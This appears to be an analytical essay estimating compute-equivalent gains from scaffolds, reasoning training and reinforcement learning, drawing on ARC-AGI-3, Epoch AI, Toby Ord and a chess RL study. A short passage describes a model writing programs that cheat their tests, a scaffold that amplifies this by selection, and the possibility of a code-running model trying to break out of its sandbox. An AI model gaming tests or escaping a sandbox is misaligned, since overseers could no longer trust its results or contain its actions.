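Recent models can still gain a lot from a change of scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with human performance. The scaffold that connects the model to the games is called a harness.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, a technique known as compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the organisation that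 runs the test soon found a larger difference in its own trials.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model under two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Reasoning effort sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

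| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points to about 80. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

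The higher scores also cost less, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 per setting instead of $26,000 to $50,000. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. LATS used about 80 times the inference compute to get its improvement, whereas here the model mostly no longer had to rework what it had already understood.

It is debatable which harness is fairer. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so part of the difference may arise because the Standard harness lowers their scores. ARC Prize keeps that harness because it tests every company's models under the same minimal conditions. Comparing one model's score on one harness with another model's score on the other is plainly a mistake. TNW describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through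 its own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

These results don't yield a CEG because they cover only one model under two scaffolds and don't show how scores under the Standard harness rise with pretraining compute. Even with that baseline curve, a score of 99.9% would be hard to place because it is so close to the maximum.

### What unchanged weights imply for values

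A prompt or scaffold does not change a model's weights or whatever values the model acquired in training. Yet the CEG was above 10 for LATS on HumanEval and above 67 for chain of thought on the last-letter task. A large CEG therefore does not show that a model has changed much from what it learned in pretraining.

*FireAct* reports results for both a scaffold and fine-tuning on the same test, HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% with a plain prompt and 31.4% with ReAct, which required no training. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 500 successful ReAct runs by GPT-4, and the score rose to 39.2%. At roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the scaffold has a CEG of about 4, and the fine-tuning adds a further factor of about 3. These figures are close even though only the fine-tuning changed the model, so a CEG alone doesn't show whether a gain came from changing the model.

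People deal with the whole system, including its prompt and scaffold, and that system may behave differently even if the model inside it is the same. Selection alone could have this effect. Suppose a model writes a program that cheats its tests in 1% of attempts. A scaffold that collects 40 independent attempts will have at least one cheating program in about 33% of runs (1 − 0.99^40). If it submits the highest-scoring program, it may well pick one that cheats, so the system could cheat much more often than the model does in a single attempt.

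A scaffold can also let a model do new things. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness that let it write and execute code, and for one maze game Astra built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. A model that can run code might try to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which the code runs, which is hardly a concern when a model can only choose moves in a game. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out.

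Anyone assessing a product's safety should therefore test it with the scaffold its users will have. But what a model retains from pretraining depends on its weights. Further training changes those weights, while a scaffold affects behaviour only until someone removes it.

A CEG can also miss changes in the system's behaviour. Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short changed the 175B model's answers more often on LogiQA than on any other test except AQuA. Yet the full reasoning raised its LogiQA score by only about 1 point, and the CEG for the 52B model was 1.3. The reasoning changed many answers, but it lost nearly as many right answers as it gained. A score can also hide a change in dispositions in this way, as in the earlier example of recklessness and timidity.

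## Reasoning training: OpenAI's o1 against GPT-4o

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, combines the two kinds of improvement covered so far. Further training changed its weights, and the model also writes far more text before it answers. A CEG calculated from its scores measures both effects together.

OpenAI trained o1 with reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL), which rewards correct final answers after a written chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. Its scores rose steadily both with more RL compute and with more time to think.

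The table shows OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time. GPQA Diamond consists of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AIME is a competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians. The middle column gives GPT-4o's score with majority voting over 64 answers.

| Test | GPT-4o, one answer (%) | GPT-4o, majority of 64 (%) | o1, one answer (%) |
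|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 56.1 | 77.3 |
| – physics | 59.5 | 68.6 | 92.8 |
| – chemistry | 40.2 | 43.0 | 64.7 |
| – biology | 61.6 | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.4 |

### From test scores to a CEG of about 9

In August 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of how much pretraining compute such gains are worth. The calculation has four steps:

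1. Collect the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that gives the score as a function of pretraining compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score.
4. Divide that figure by GPT-4o's training compute.

The Minerva estimates used a straight line, which eventually passes 100%. A sigmoid levels off instead. In its simplest form it is

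P(C) = σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

where σ is again the logistic function. Let L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If GPT-4o lies on the curve with score p, and o1 has score p∗, then

CEG = 10^((L(p∗) − L(p))/b)

This is the log-linear formula with log-odds in place of points, so gaining a point near the top of the scale corresponds to a larger increase in compute than gaining one in the middle. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to 75%. Then an improvement from 50% to 60% has a CEG of about 2.3, while an improvement from 85% to 95% has a CEG of about 13.

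Epoch AI calculated a CEG of roughly 9 for o1 relative to GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation with o1-preview and the later o3. It also added two benchmarks, the hardest problems in MATH and OTIS Mock AIME, which is modelled on the AIME competition exam. The CEGs were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

Epoch AI considered this gain plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these tests. Later scaling fits by Gundlach and colleagues make that look doubtful. If we extend them to 10^23 operations, the Transformer needs about 600 times less compute than an LSTM, although this is a very long extrapolation and concerns loss instead of test scores.

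The CEG of 10 is impressive partly because Epoch AI assumes that reasoning training added less than 20% to training compute. OpenAI has not published the amount, so Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses other companies' models as evidence. DeepSeek-R1, which scores about as well as o1, used an estimated 6 × 10^23 operations for reasoning RL, or about 20% of its pretraining compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%, but both had first been trained on chains of thought from other reasoning models.

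The assumption is harder to defend for o3. An OpenAI chart shows o3 with ten times o1's training compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean reasoning compute. If both models started from GPT-4o, o3's reasoning training could stay below 20% of pretraining compute only if o1's was below 2%, a tenth of R1's share. That is possible if GPT-4o's pretraining was much larger than DeepSeek's. As reasoning RL grows, the comparison has to include its compute. If it took as much compute as pretraining, a CEG of 10 would be a net gain of 5.

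### Training and longer thinking

Epoch AI also examined two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a standard mode and an extended thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* calls the standard mode an "upgraded version" of 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI infers from this that 3.7 Sonnet may be the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. The CEGs for this pair were again between 1 and 100.

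3.7 Sonnet uses the same weights in both modes, so its gain over 3.5 Sonnet can be divided between training and longer thinking. Epoch AI calculated the CEG of 3.7 Sonnet over 3.5 Sonnet in standard mode and with extended thinking at three settings. Dividing each CEG with extended thinking by the CEG in standard mode gives the factor from longer thinking. On average, this was about as large as the factor from training. Because the factors multiply, an even split of a CEG of 10 gives about 3.2 to each.

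Attributing the whole factor of 10 to training would therefore overstate training's effect about threefold. The remaining factor of about three resembles the gain from a scaffold, since it disappears when the user turns extended thinking off. It also makes every answer more expensive, because 3.7 Sonnet's output is 10 to 20 times as long with extended thinking.

Even using 3.7 Sonnet's standard mode doesn't isolate the effect of training, since it writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Toby Ord corrects for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), using the same data. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its output length, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. He measured how far 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line at its own output length. He credits this gap to training and the rest of the improvement to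 longer output.

| Test | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The correction matters on MATH, where making the output up to 30 times as long adds 28 points, or about 5.7 per doubling. If the standard mode writes twice as much as 3.5 Sonnet, its advantage should be about 12 points. Nearly half of that would come from length, but the even split attributed all of it to training.

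Ord divides score points while Epoch AI divides factors of compute, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Scores also can't rise in a straight line all the way to 100%. Ord accepts that a curve would make the Mock AIME split less extreme, but with every sigmoid he fits, longer output still contributes more than training.

Neither analysis shows what 3.5 Sonnet would have scored if it had written 30 times as much, so neither shows that the training did little. In OpenAI's figures, taking the majority of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.1 on AIME, whereas o1 with a single answer beat GPT-4o's single-answer score by 26.7 and 65.1 points. Voting is a crude way to use inference compute, but the result suggests that a model without reasoning training gains little from extra tokens.

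Most of the gain apparently requires both the training and the longer output. Ord similarly says that RL teaches the model to use longer chains productively. How much of the gain we credit to each therefore depends on which we add first. If we add longer output first, the gain is small, and the training gets most of the credit. Whether training creates the ability to use longer chains or draws out one the model already had is a separate question.

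Ord's percentages describe one pair of early models, and the balance changes as models improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees that gains from RL come largely through longer output, but finds that newer models need less output for the same score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December.

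### Where reasoning training helped little

Reasoning gains vary between tests, as Minerva's did. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Gains also vary within GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's scores rose by 33.3 points in physics, 24.5 in chemistry and only 7.6 in biology. If additional pretraining improved the log-odds equally in all three subjects, an overall CEG of 9 would correspond to about 50 in physics, 6 in chemistry and 2 in biology. That assumption is probably wrong in detail, but a single CEG for "science questions" clearly obscures large differences between subjects.

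Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on the tests in its database. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the tests, which means a CEG of about 1, and scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others. Scores over time show barely any benefit from reasoning on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a creative-writing test by Lech Mazur. In a comparison by OpenAI, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks.

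Epoch AI favours the explanation that some answers are easier to check than others. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, which gives training a clear signal, but judging whether a story is coherent and engaging is much harder. Developers have also worked especially hard on mathematics.

GeoBench doesn't fit this explanation well, because a location is easy to check. Epoch AI suggests that the models' ability to interpret images may limit their scores there. Yet reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, which also involves images. They also do well on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. On that test, o1 and the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, which is known for good writing and probably had more training compute. Epoch AI still thinks ease of checking matters, but finds it hard to predict the gain on any particular test.

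The 10% figure probably makes reasoning training look more general than it is. As Epoch AI acknowledges, benchmarks tend to have closed questions with easily checked answers, and reasoning models do best on such tasks. Much ordinary work is more open-ended and harder to check.

### Guessed pairs and fictional training runs

The companies have not said exactly which model each reasoning model started from. For example, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If the real starting model was stronger than the assumed one, the CEG for reasoning training includes progress that came earlier. Epoch AI could not resolve this uncertainty with other model families, because it had too few models to fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. The DeepSeek comparison is also complicated because DeepSeek-V3, the supposed non-reasoning model, had already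 learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

The baseline curve is also questionable because it treats compute as the only difference between GPT models, although newer ones also benefited from better pretraining methods. Epoch AI warns that this can make the curve too steep and the CEG too low.

The estimate could also be too high, because the last step divides by GPT-4o's actual compute even if GPT-4o doesn't lie on the curve. If GPT-4o scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with twice its compute, a factor of 2 in the CEG of 9 would have existed before reasoning training, and the corrected figure would be 4.5. Without better data, we can't tell which error is larger.

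Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, could also distort the result, raising the measured CEG if the reasoning model was trained on more of the questions and lowering it if the larger baseline models were.

Another problem with very large CEGs is that, as Epoch AI notes, there isn't enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than those of today's biggest models. Synthetic data might fill the gap, but would probably change how scores rise with compute. A CEG that large doesn't describe a real alternative to reasoning RL, because nobody could train the equivalent model by ordinary pretraining.

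### Annual rates that include post-training

No better estimate for reasoning training seems to have appeared since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the institute's work up to September 2026, includes no later CEG for reasoning training. Newer estimates that cover post-training are annual rates for all improvements combined. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Epoch AI guessed that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The match with the CEG of 10 is a coincidence, because that CEG measures a single gain rather than a yearly rate.

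*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports faster progress. It measures "catch-up", the rate at which developers reduce the training compute needed to match an existing capability level. For each level on a combined index of tests, it fits a line over time through the models that set a new record for low training compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives a reduction of about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expects about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

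MIRI describes these rates as including post-training, whereas Epoch AI classifies them as "mostly pre-training". Both descriptions are defensible. The scores come from finished models, with reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so they include the benefits of reasoning training and longer thinking. But the compute figures exclude inference and generally cover only pretraining. The calculation therefore includes the gains from reasoning training but omits most of the compute used to achieve them.

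The dispute over the estimate is partly about this omission. Later models are more likely to be reasoning models, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is really compute moved to inference. The defence is that a dangerous task usually costs little to run compared with a malicious user's budget, so what matters is whether the model can do it at all. That is a reasonable argument about misuse, but it doesn't show what training contributed. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that reasoning supplied a single factor of 10 over two years of data. That is about 3.2 a year, and without it the rates of 16 and 60 would fall to about 5 and 19.

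The method is also too noisy to isolate the effect of reasoning training. At one capability level it gives a 30,000-fold reduction a year, which Epoch AI calls ludicrous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes similar direct comparisons between models, but only as a check on its main estimate. Those comparisons give a central figure of 10-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold.

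Byrnes doesn't put reasoning training on this scale. His essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He places reasoning RL and long chains of thought, along with tools and training on human preferences, in a separate category of changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

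Byrnes is right that reasoning training has no general efficiency factor, but a CEG for one named test can still be meaningful. A smaller model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, and a CEG quantifies that gain, but its value depends on the performance measure. One of the efficiency estimates that Byrnes disputes is based on how well models predict text. Reasoning RL doesn't train a model to do that better, so its CEG on that measure may well be 1 or less, even if it is 10 on a mathematics exam.

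## Toby Ord's estimate of what more reinforcement learning buys

Epoch AI's CEG of about 10 for o1 covers everything that reasoning training added to the model. A developer planning the next training run needs a different figure, the gain from multiplying the RL that a model already gets. Ord estimated that gain in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay of October 2025. He concluded that RL compute would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold to improve a model as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between successive GPT models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. His argument runs as follows:

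1. In OpenAI's published charts, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raises scores as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. RL needs two orders of magnitude (tenfold steps) for each order of inference.
2. Earlier research suggests that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth a 100-fold increase in training compute. Inference needs 1.5 orders for each order of pretraining.
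3. RL therefore needs 2 × 1.5 = 3 orders for each order of pretraining.

Ord took the comparison between RL and inference from measurements on reasoning models, and the one between inference and pretraining from studies of other systems.

### RL compared with inference

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its AIME scores, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. Over a 100-fold increase in compute, the score rose from about 33% to 66% with RL and from about 20% to 80% with inference. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, which implies that a 60-point gain would take 10,000 times the RL compute. Without rounding, it would take about 4,300 times. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and o3 on another version of AIME shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. That slope gives about 7,400, so 10,000 is a fair round number for these two charts.

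Ord also compares how many tokens the models need to reach the same performance. As his rule predicts, o1 needs about three times as many as o3, which had ten times as much RL. The ratio between o3 and GPT-5 is also about three, but this is weaker support for the rule because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 received. He infers another tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that one should take the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because the slopes come from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers matter less than they seem to, because Ord's preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a version that marks relative compute and confirms the 100-fold ranges.

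Epoch AI's other, more serious objection is that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was a tiny part of the cost, and that better methods have probably steepened the curve since. Epoch AI also notes that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, the gain from RL can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference compute.

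### Inference compared with pretraining

Ord has two sources for this comparison. Jones (2021) studied board games. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written more than a year before o1, examines several techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it takes less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Villalobos and Atkinson as saying that techniques and domains vary too much for precise numbers.

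In an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord estimated that a tenfold increase in inference compute is often worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pretraining compute. Matching one order of magnitude of pretraining therefore takes between one and two orders of magnitude of inference, with a midpoint of 1.5.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* includes language model data that can be used to check Ord's assumption. One model needed 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while a model with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. On this one test, inference substituted for training better than Ord assumed.

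### How far an error carries

If a 10^r-fold increase in RL compute matches a 10-fold increase in inference compute, and a 10^s-fold increase in inference compute matches a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, then a P^(r × s)-fold increase in RL compute matches a P-fold increase in pretraining compute. The table shows the result for a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

| Assumption | r | s | Matching increase in RL compute |
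|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 2 | 1.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Low end of his earlier range for inference | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| High end of that range | 2 | 2 | 100,000,000 |
| MIRI's token counts | 2 | 1.16 | 43,000 |
| RL curve twice as steep | 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Steeper RL curve and low end for inference | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Both slopes are in the exponent, so modest errors in them change the answer a lot. Halving r reduces it from a million to a thousand. If the 1,000-fold inference figure is off by a factor of 10, the answer changes by a factor of 100. Under all these assumptions, an order of magnitude more RL compute is worth no more than an order of magnitude more pretraining compute, but the assumptions barely constrain the size of the difference.

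AIME could not confirm the full estimate because scores cannot exceed 100%. The RL curve for o1 starts at 33%, and six tenfold increases in compute, at about 16 points each, would add about 95 points. The estimate assumes that an exchange rate from the middle of one test's scale also holds on harder tests.

Ord connects the poor returns to how little information RL provides per unit of compute, which he estimates is less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction provides. Readers objected that a constant difference in efficiency shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without making it shallower. The slope would change only if RL became less efficient as training proceeded.

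Longer answers could have that effect. Suppose each answer gets a single right-or-wrong signal and answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. That would explain a factor of two in the exponent but not a factor of three, and developers could reduce the effect by limiting the length of answers.

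### The average rate and the marginal rate

Ord's estimate is consistent with o1's tenfold gain from a small amount of RL. The CEG of 10 comes from comparing a model that had reasoning RL with one that had none, whereas Ord's rate applies when a developer multiplies the amount of RL already in use.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose pretraining used 1 unit of compute, and o1's reasoning RL used 0.01 units (Ord's rough figure) and produced a CEG of 10. Matching that gain by pretraining would have taken 9 more units. Suppose also that Ord's rate applies to every later tenfold increase in RL. Each increase is then worth a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, which would take 1.15 more units of pretraining.

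| RL compute, before and after | Extra RL | Extra pretraining for the same gain | Pretraining replaced per unit of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 13 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1.15 | 0.13 |

The average rate is the whole gain from RL divided by all the compute used for it, while the marginal rate is the next gain divided by the compute added to get it. When RL compute equals pretraining compute in this example, the total gain is a factor of about 46, so each unit of RL compute has replaced 45 units of pretraining compute on average. Over the next tenfold increase in RL compute, each added unit replaces only 0.13 units, about 1/350 of the average rate.

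The figure of 900 is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published o1's RL compute and part of the CEG comes from longer thinking. If the RL took 20% as much compute as pretraining, the upper limit that Epoch AI assumed, the figure would be 45. Still, a large early return is typical. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a model often makes about 80% of its accuracy gain in the first few steps of an RL run.

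The two estimates roughly agree. OpenAI's later chart covers three orders of magnitude of RL compute for o1, which at Ord's rate are equivalent to one order of magnitude of pretraining compute, or a CEG of 10. The agreement may be a coincidence, because a logarithmic axis can't show the starting point of no RL.

### ScaleRL and the ceiling

Ord's rate is constant, but he expects the straight lines in OpenAI's charts to be the middle of an S-curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. Their formula for the success rate R after RL compute C is

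R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

Extra RL compute adds much less as a model nears the ceiling, A. Khatri and colleagues report a B of about 2 for ScaleRL, their combined recipe. With that value, RL compute of ten times C_mid brings a model to 99% of its possible gain, and the next tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point of that gain. If more pretraining could lift the score above A, no amount of the same RL would match it, and Ord's figure of a million would be too low.

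But a developer can raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, well outside the 0.02 margin of error. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, while many other choices mostly affected how fast the model reached it. ScaleRL's curve was also more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. This is Epoch AI's main evidence that Ord's slope may be out of date, though those runs were far smaller than o1's.

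Model size mattered as well. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. The value of RL therefore depends on the pretrained model, so any single conversion rate between RL and pretraining compute can only be approximate.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 might look like evidence against Ord's estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to the growth of post-training. Before reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining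 compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training performs as well. Post-training spending doesn't change, so the saving comes from a better technique rather than more compute. Like the CEG of 10, this example describes the total gain from introducing reasoning RL.

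Epoch AI also claims that, at the margin, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. That does conflict with Ord's estimate, by which tripling RL compute is worth only a 1.44-fold increase in pretraining compute (3^(1/3)). But OpenAI's decision can't show who is right, because RL would have been the better choice at either rate. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget costs an extra $4 million. Even at Ord's rate, if all of that budget went to RL, the gain would match about $88 million of extra pretraining on a $200 million model.

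Epoch AI thinks OpenAI then stopped short of GPT-4.5's total training compute because it lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release. Epoch expected growth in post-training compute to slow within little more than a year, once tripling it would mean nearly tripling the whole training budget.

Ord's forecast rests on the same arithmetic. An xAI chart suggests that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5 before further scaling would add heavily to total training compute. In a preprint a month later, he allowed for "10x or 100x".

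### Evidence from 2026

Newer reports show that RL gains continue over long runs. Meta reported in April 2026 that the success rate of its Muse Spark model on training problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Both results are consistent with Ord's assumption of a straight line on a logarithmic axis. His forecast depends on how steep that line is when measured in units of pretraining. Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, since each one uses more compute if answers get longer.

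Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well such curves predict later scores. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which brought the total compute to nearly twice that used by step 200. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores.

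If a change in the training data can determine which of the two shapes appears over a twofold increase in compute, an extrapolation over a millionfold increase deserves little trust. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which varies pretraining and RL together and so doesn't need to make the comparison through inference, also reports that researchers can't locate the ceiling reliably without very long runs.

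Ord's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about the trend. RL brought exceptionally large gains for the compute it used while it was a small part of training, and its advantage over pretraining shrinks as the two approach the same size. The factor of a million is a rough guess about the marginal rate, so it is no reason to think that RL has contributed little to existing models. That contribution depends on the average rate, which may be hundreds of times more favourable. The tenfold gain from o1 also doesn't mean that ten times as much RL would bring another tenfold gain.

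## A chess experiment that varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning

Unlike Ord, Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues compare pretraining with RL directly. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they train small language models to play chess, using 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

The same experiment on frontier models would be too expensive, and their pretraining text is so large and varied that nobody can say which skills a model had before RL. In chess, even small models play reasonably well, and researchers can choose exactly which games go into pretraining. A program can check every move of a puzzle against the solution. Most positions allow only a few dozen legal moves, so researchers can estimate how likely a model is to play each one before and after RL.

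The training had three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, and there are only 81 different tokens.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The models learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. This chain of thought consists entirely of chess moves.
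3. **RL.** The models attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution, and 0 otherwise.

The 36 combinations cover four model sizes (20M, 50M, 200M and 680M parameters), with eight to eleven amounts of pretraining for each. To keep the test fair, Shen and colleagues removed from the pretraining data every game that passed through a puzzle position. They count 6 operations per parameter for each token of pretraining and 10 for each token of RL: 2 to generate it, 2 to compare the model with a reference copy and 6 to update the weights. Equal numbers of operations can take very different amounts of time, so the results don't translate directly into money.

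### The joint law

One equation summarises the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

The symbols mean the following:

- R is the share of puzzles that the model solves in a single attempt.
- L is the pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting moves in human games that it has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens.
- C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 operations.
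- f(L) is the score that a model with loss L reaches when its RL compute equals C_ref.
- g(N, T) is the amount by which the score rises with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pretraining therefore affects the score in two ways. A lower pretraining loss raises the score at a given amount of RL, and more pretraining tokens make the score rise faster as RL continues. Shen and colleagues fitted the equation to puzzles of intermediate difficulty because the stronger models scored close to the maximum on easy ones.

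They chose an exponential curve for f, with f(L) = 0.031 + 130 e^(−12.85 L). On this curve, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the score from 14% to 24%, and reducing it further to 0.45 raises the score to 43%. They made g linear in log₁₀ T and log₁₀ N. A tenfold increase in tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. A tenfold increase in parameters adds between 0.4 and 1.4 points, depending on which model size they leave out of the fit.

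When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 points. When they left out all runs of one model size, the error was less than 2 points for each of the three smaller sizes but nearly 5 for the 680M model, so the equation is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it.

It also has no ceiling. Only the 20M runs lasted long enough to estimate one. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. If those estimates are right, no amount of the same RL would let the most weakly pretrained 20M model match the best one.

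### The exchange rate between pretraining and RL

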